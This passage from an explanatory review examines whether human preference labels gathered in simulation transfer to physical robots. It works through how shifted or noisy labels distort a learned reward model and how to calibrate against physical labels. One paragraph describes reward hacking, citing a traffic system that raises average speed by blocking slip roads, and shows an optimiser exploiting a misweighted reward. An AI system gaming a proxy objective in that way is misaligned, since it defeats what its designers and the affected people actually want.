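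Their conclusion should be more cautious, because their data do not rule out a large effect on engagement. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average correlation ran from −0.41 to 0.04, and a correlation of −0.41 corresponds to a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. Results also varied across the experiments, and sampling error does not explain between 64 and 79 per cent of that variation. An average near zero may therefore combine experiments in which the physical robot scored higher with others in which it scored lower, as averaging the shifts in the table above would.

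The two reviews may conflict less than they appear to. Li compared physical presence with screens. In the analysis by Esterwood and colleagues, the average correlation for social presence was −0.25 for screens and almost exactly zero for virtual reality. Li's conclusion may therefore apply more to screens than to headsets, although neither correlation was significant and their intervals overlap widely.

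Connor Esterwood, Lionel Robert and two colleagues have since argued in *Science Robotics* that researchers should ask when, where and for whom virtual robots are valid, instead of whether they are valid (described in Hindi, 2026, *Do robots need bodies?*, University of Michigan). A physical robot may be essential for studying handovers, movement through a shared space or physical risk, while a virtual one may be enough for speech, persuasion or social signals.

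This is a better question, and the table supports part of the answer, since the clearest failures involve distance and bodily motion. But persuasion is a strange example of something that transfers, because Li found that physical presence improves it. Robert himself says that "we really do not know yet". Researchers have hardly studied whose judgments transfer. Wei found that professional drivers could tell versions of a system apart when ordinary drivers could not, but only within one simulator.

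Neither side of this debate says much about danger. Physical presence may make people enjoy a talking robot more, but it may also make them want a two-tonne truck to stay farther away.

### What the experiments leave out

Large samples are rare, mostly because physical experiments are slow. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) tested several robot behaviours in an online video study, then took only two conditions to the real location because of the number of participants likely to be available. Cutting conditions makes sense, but it removes most of the information about how people rank them.

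None of the experiments in the table collected preference labels in both simulation and physical reality. *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (2022) came fairly close. In virtual reality, people preferred a controller trained on their own demonstrations to two standard ones. They then watched it drive a physical robot and found it comfortable. But they did not see the standard controllers drive the robot, so nobody knows whether they would still have preferred their own.

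Repeated judgments, which researchers need to measure retest agreement, are just as scarce.

Apart from cars, the order picker is the clearest case of a machine that could badly injure someone, and even there the researchers kept to permitted safety distances. Ethics and safety rules limit every physical comparison to behaviour that is already fairly safe. Engineers most want a simulation for behaviour outside that range, where no one can check the simulation against physical reality.

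Exposure is also short. The experiments that Hepperle and Wölfel reviewed lasted 41 minutes on average, excluding one eight-hour study. Schneider and Bengler list repetitive scenarios among the limitations of pedestrian simulators. Forty minutes of similar trials may bore participants, and it is far too short to show how they would feel about a robot after working beside it for a month.

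## What shifted judgments do to a reward model

Without preference labels from both simulation and physical reality, we can estimate how shifted judgments affect a trained reward model only by calculation. The Bradley–Terry formula makes this fairly easy because different kinds of shift change the scores in different ways.

Take an invented robot that can pass a person at any clearance c, in metres. People standing beside the physical robot like having room but dislike long detours, and their choices follow the score

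r(c) = 1.5c − c².

The best clearance is 0.75 metres, which scores 0.56. A pass at 1.3 metres scores 0.26 and one at 0.9 metres scores 0.54, so the formula predicts that people will choose the wider pass 43 per cent of the time. The table shows what would happen if a simulation distorted their judgments in one of four ways.

| Effect of the simulation | Score in simulation | Choose 1.3 m over 0.9 m | Best clearance |
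|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5c − c² | 43% | 0.75 m |
| Lowers every score by 1 | 1.5c − c² − 1 | 43% | 0.75 m |
| Doubles every score | 3c − 2c² | 36% | 0.75 m |
| Doubles the weight on clearance | 3c − c² | 58% | 1.50 m |
| Reverses one label in five at random | 1.5c − c² | 46% | 0.75 m |

### Offsets and thresholds

Lowering every score by one leaves the labels unchanged, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. But if people accept any pass that scores at least 0.25, they would accept every clearance from about 0.19 to 1.31 metres with the physical robot. In the simulation, even the best pass scores −0.44, so they would reject them all, much as a factory might reject a good path because of its headset ratings. An engineer could not detect this from the A-or-B labels alone. Asking people whether each pass was acceptable would reveal the problem, but the engineer would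 need answers given beside the physical robot to set the threshold correctly.

An offset in people's ratings cancels only if it is the same for both runs being compared. If a headset makes people slightly more uneasy every second, the slower run's rating drops more, and some preference labels will change.

A constant added to the reward at every step after the labels are collected can also lengthen the robot's route, which may be what happened to the policy trained on first-person video. If the two clips in each pair are the same length, adding 0.1 to the score of every step doesn't change the model's predictions, but it gives the robot an extra point for taking ten more steps. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that comparisons do not uniquely determine the reward at each step. They penalise large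 scores and sudden jumps when they fit the model, which pulls any such constant towards zero. That is a sensible convention, but we can't tell from the labels that zero is right.

### Scale, noise and the task reward

If a simulation doubles every score, people look more decisive, but they still rank the clearances in the same order. A robot trained only on the learned reward would still pass at 0.75 metres.

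The scale starts to matter when engineers add a task reward, as de Heuvel and colleagues did. Suppose the task reward charges the robot 0.5 points per metre of clearance for lost time, and the simulation multiplies people's scores by k. The robot then maximises

k(1.5c − c²) − 0.5c,

which is highest at c = 0.75 − 0.25/k. With undistorted labels (k = 1) the robot passes at 0.50 metres, and with doubled scores it passes at about 0.63 metres.

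Random errors have the opposite effect. When one label in five is reversed, the fitted gap between the two passes shrinks from 0.28 to 0.17. For close pairs like this one, errors at that rate multiply every gap by about 0.6, and k = 0.6 gives a clearance of about 0.33 metres. The robot passes a third closer than it should, even though nobody's preferences have changed, because inconsistent labels shrink the fitted gap just as indifference would.

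More labels will not solve this. Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, point out that the scale of a model fitted only to comparisons carries little meaning. Labels show the strength of a preference only relative to the noise in people's choices, so a simulation that makes people care twice as much produces the same labels as one that halves the noise. To set the scale, researchers could ask how many seconds of delay people would accept for a wider pass.

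Many engineers instead rescale the rewards to a standard range. Nayak and colleagues normalise both the task reward and the learned reward, then give the learned one a weight of 0.1 or 0.2. Rescaling largely undoes any stretching or shrinking by the simulation, but it also discards any information in the labels about how strongly people feel. The balance between the two rewards then depends on a weight the engineer picks. De Heuvel and colleagues chose 0.2 by trial and error to keep training stable, so their weight doesn't reflect how much people care about the robot's route.

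Noise also makes labels less informative. If a share e of labels is reversed at random, the majority's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e. If 73 per cent of people would choose path A without errors, an experiment needs about 34 independent labels for an 80 per cent chance of finding a significant majority. With one label in five reversed, the majority falls to 64 per cent and the experiment needs about 100 labels.

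*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of this kind of training, gives a rough idea of how much efficiency is lost when real people provide the labels. On simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as computer-generated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On one task the human labels did better, apparently because the researchers had told people to prefer a robot that stood upright. But each human result came from a single training run.

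Errors are probably most common when two behaviours look alike. *DAPPER* (2025), a paper on teaching robots skills from preferences, warns that people may pick one in such cases instead of saying they can't tell the difference.

Some inconsistency is systematic. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined the scores that 50 people gave to computer-controlled players as the players learned three on-screen tasks. People often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, which Ji and Chen attribute to rising expectations. Their evidence is a set of plots, and they do not report a rate of retest agreement. They turned the scores into preferences by comparing only those given within about five seconds of each other, when a person's standard should hardly have changed. A slow drift then shifts both scores by about the same amount, so it cancels out in the comparison. Ordinary A-or-B labels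 have much the same advantage over ratings, provided that people see the two runs close together.

### A small change in labels and a large change in behaviour

The most damaging shift in the table is the change in weight. Suppose a headset makes the robot look too close, and volunteers therefore value each metre of clearance twice as much as they would beside the physical robot. Their score is 3c − c² instead of 1.5c − c². For passes at 1.3 and 0.9 metres, the differences are

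simulation: 2.21 − 1.89 = 0.32, so 58 per cent choose the wider pass

physical robot: 0.26 − 0.54 = −0.28, so 43 per cent choose the wider pass.

This disagreement looks modest, and an experiment would need about 170 independent labels on this pair in each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Yet a robot trained on the simulated labels would pass at 1.5 metres, twice the clearance that people really want. By their real standard, that pass scores 1.5 × 1.5 − 1.5² = 0, compared with 0.56 for the best one, so all the value that the robot could have provided is lost.

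If the engineer had used the labels only to choose between 1.3 and 0.9 metres, the loss from the wrong choice would have been 0.28. The loss doubles because training searches every possible clearance, including ones the volunteers never saw. The simulated score is too high by 1.5c, so searching for the highest score pulls the robot towards larger clearances, where the reward model is more wrong.

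This is a mild case of reward hacking, in which a machine earns a high score by doing something its designers did not want. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) gives the example of a traffic system rewarded for high average speed. Cars could raise the average by blocking the slip roads onto the motorway. Average speed may be a good way to compare two ordinary days of traffic, but it is a bad target for a system that can change how everyone drives.

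The invented shift is also large. In this example the loss equals the square of the error in clearance, so small errors produce a very small loss. The policies that de Heuvel and colleagues trained on headset and top-down labels differed by 13 cm. If people's real preferences matched one of those policies, the other would lose only 0.13², or about 0.02 points. Optimisation makes a large shift in weights much worse, but an engineer can probably ignore a small one unless a safety limit lies between the two clearances.

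A feature missing from the simulation is an extreme case, because its weight is zero. The headset study *Point of View* deliberately excluded influences such as the noise a real robot makes, to isolate the effect of perspective. That is good experimental design, but labels from a silent simulation would not teach a robot to drive more quietly, however many were collected.

People may also combine the features differently in simulation. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) studies robots whose actions can have several outcomes, depending on what pedestrians do. It compares labellers who weigh each outcome by its true probability with labellers who distort the probabilities, for instance by giving a rare collision extra weight. The learned reward led to better choices when the learning method assumed the right kind of labeller. All the labellers were computer programs,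 but the result suggests that simulation could also mislead a reward model by changing how people weigh risk. If people give a small chance of collision less weight in a headset than beside a physical robot, adjusting the weight on clearance will not fully correct the model.

### Who supplies the labels and who judges the robot

Much recent work on preference-based robot learning could not detect any of these shifts, because people did not supply the labels. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, takes its labels from the emotion scores of simulated passengers, on the assumption that a passenger prefers the trip with the higher average score.

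*SPLC* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot to move through crowds using "social preferences" generated by a set of rules. Under these rules, a stretch of driving without a collision always beats one with a collision. Otherwise, the stretch that gets further towards the goal is labelled as preferred with about 70 per cent confidence, and time spent too close to pedestrians can move that figure only to about 62 or 78 per cent. A robot that gains a few centimetres by repeatedly crowding people without colliding is therefore always preferred to one that hangs back.

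Chen and colleagues report that their rules produced better robots than human labels did. With one training method, 95 per cent of runs succeeded with the rules and 83 per cent with human labels, a gap they attribute to the labellers' subjectivity. But they judged the robots by success, collisions and time, which are close to what the rules reward, and the labellers may have cared about something else. The researchers then ran the trained robot among five pedestrians, and it reached its goal without hitting anyone. They report no ratings from the pedestrians, who could have said whether the robot's behaviour felt considerate.

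When people do supply labels, they mostly look at a screen. In *CRED* (2026), participants chose between simulated paths drawn as arrows. The researchers told them that crossing grass might waste energy, so that there would be a correct answer to recover, and later ran the learned rewards on physical robots. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) had people look at five images and describe how a robot should drive there, but the robot did not act on those preferences during the study. Nayak and colleagues used 350 human-labelled pairs of simulated clips and tested the resulting policies in simulation.

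The largest collection of labels is in *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang et al., 2025), which ranks six robot-control systems using 8,749 comparisons of simulated videos. That is about 580 comparisons for each pair of systems, enough to estimate a preference to within about four percentage points. A sample this large removes most of the random noise, but not a shift that affects everyone who watches a simulation. Jangir and colleagues also recreated one task physically, putting a carrot on a plate. Two systems succeeded in both settings and one failed in both. This is some evidence that success transfers, but they did not compare people's preferences across the two settings.

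Other researchers avoid part of the problem by filming physical robots. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, had people compare a robot arm's runs on qualities they named themselves, such as speed or care. For a task that involved moving toast to a plate, 295 pairs of runs yielded more than 1,477 judgments under 41 names. Judging which run was better overall would have been hard, because one might pick up the toast with the gripper, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast.

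This method could help to locate a change in how people weight different qualities. People in a headset and people beside a physical robot may agree about which path left more room but disagree about how much that matters. Separate labels would show that the judgment about room transferred, but they would not determine how to trade room against speed. In the system built by Torne and colleagues, that trade-off depends on the target scores that someone sets for each quality.

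Physical tests usually measure whether the robot completes its task. *PrefO2O* (2026), which reuses preferences from earlier tasks, reports that a physical arm stacked cubes in 7 of 10 attempts and moved objects into a container in 6 of 10. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) used mostly computer-generated labels, along with some from five volunteers who watched animations, and then judged a physical arm by where it left a cube. These measures are reasonable for stacking cubes, where nobody's comfort is at stake, but a robot that drives among people must also behave in a way they are comfortable with. None of these projects seems to have asked people near the finished robot whether they liked how it behaved.

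### A direct comparison of stopping distances

The closest thing to a direct test is *An Interactive Augmented Reality Interface for Personalized Proxemics Modeling* (Nigro, O'Connell and colleagues, 2024). About two dozen university students stopped a small home robot called Kuri as it approached. Each student did this with the physical robot and with a virtual version on a tablet that showed the real room through its camera, in a random and balanced order.

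The gap between a student's average stopping distances in the two conditions ranged from zero to almost a metre. The published figures are absolute differences, so they don't show whether students generally kept the virtual robot farther away. Some of the gap may come from how quickly each robot stopped. The physical robot moved at 0.33 metres per second and took about a second to halt after the signal, long enough to travel another 33 cm, while the virtual one stopped almost at once.

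Nigro and colleagues then fitted a model that predicts physical stopping distances from tablet ones. It reduced the error by 58 to 88 per cent for the students they tested it on, which suggests that a correction can work even when the raw distances disagree badly. But these students had some of the largest gaps between the two distances, and so the most room for improvement. The same correction could make predictions worse for a student whose distances already matched.

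They also trained a separate model to predict each student's discomfort at different distances. Adding the student's own tablet answers cut its error by 27 per cent on average. The test data also came from the tablet, so this shows that the model learned how students respond to the virtual robot, not that it could predict their discomfort in person.

### Calibrating with physical labels

An engineer can apply the same idea to preference labels. Most labels would still come from simulation, but the same people would also judge a sample of the pairs beside the physical robot. They would judge some pairs more than once in each setting.

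If 80 per cent of labels match between the settings, the engineer needs about 246 independent pairs to estimate that figure to within five percentage points:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

Labels from one person count for less than the same number from different people, because some people are more consistent than others. The spread between volunteers in the study by de Heuvel and colleagues suggests that, with 25 pairs per person, an engineer would need between 1.1 and 2.3 times as many labels, or roughly 11 to 23 people. Physical runs are slow, but the experiment is feasible for a small robot.

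The next step is to work out how much agreement to expect if only noise separates the settings. Call the retest agreement R₁ in simulation and R₂ beside the robot. If people have stable preferences and make errors independently, the expected agreement between settings is

½ + ½ √((2R₁ − 1)(2R₂ − 1)).

If retest agreement is 80 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent beside the robot, judgments in the two settings should agree 77 per cent of the time when the simulation reverses no preferences. If an engineer finds only 68 per cent agreement, the simulation has probably reversed about 16 per cent of preferences.

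A serious shift in judgments can leave the agreement rate almost unchanged. In the clearance example, a person who judged the passes at 1.3 and 0.9 metres twice would give the same label about 51 per cent of the time within one setting and 49 per cent across the two settings. Hardly any experiment could detect that difference, even though the resulting robot would pass at twice the right distance.

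It is therefore better to fit the weights in each setting and test directly whether they differ. Noise shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the engineer should compare the ratio between them, which determines the best clearance. In the example, the ratio of the clearance weight to the detour weight is 1.5 beside the robot and 3 in the simulation. If one setting were merely noisier, the ratio would be the same in both.

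The number of labels needed depends heavily on which pair of passes people compare. Between passes at 2 metres and 0.5 metres, 68 per cent of people in the simulation would choose the wider one, compared with 18 per cent beside the robot. Fewer than 20 independent labels in each setting would probably reveal this difference, compared with about 170 for the closer pair. But this assumes that the formula holds over the whole range and that engineers can safely let the robot pass at half a metre, as they easily could with a knee-high robot but not with a two-tonne truck.

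Simulated labels are still useful once the engineer has some physical ones. Theiner and colleagues describe a model that starts from approximate data that is easy to collect, then adds a correction fitted to a few comparisons that are harder to collect. They used it to adjust how an automated car accelerates, brakes and corners. The approximate data came from a model of how a range of people drive, and the comparisons came from a computer program that played the passenger, based on one driver's data. Before seeing any comparisons, their method did as well as an ordinary method did after 10 to 15, each involving two drives. An engineer could use headset labels as the approximate data and physical labels as the comparisons. Because the passenger was a program, the result does not show how well the method works with real people.

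Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also add a correction to an imperfect reward, but pay more attention to where it is needed. They train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a trusted policy, and use them to correct the reward before training again. Their method mostly lowers scores that were too high, because training exploits those errors. It needed far fewer labels than learning a reward from scratch, although the labels were again computer-generated.

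For the invented robot, this would mean comparing the new policy's pass at 1.5 metres with an older policy's pass at, for example, 0.75 metres. Based on the simulated labels, 64 per cent of people would prefer the new policy, but beside the physical robot only 36 per cent would. About 100 independent labels from people beside the physical robot would be enough to show that most preferred the old policy. This final comparison is worth making even if the earlier calibration looked good, because the trained robot may do things that weren't in any of the original pairs.

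Calibration has limits that more labels won't remove. The correction may not work for another robot or headset. Near misses are too dangerous to stage, so engineers would have to apply the correction to them without testing it there.
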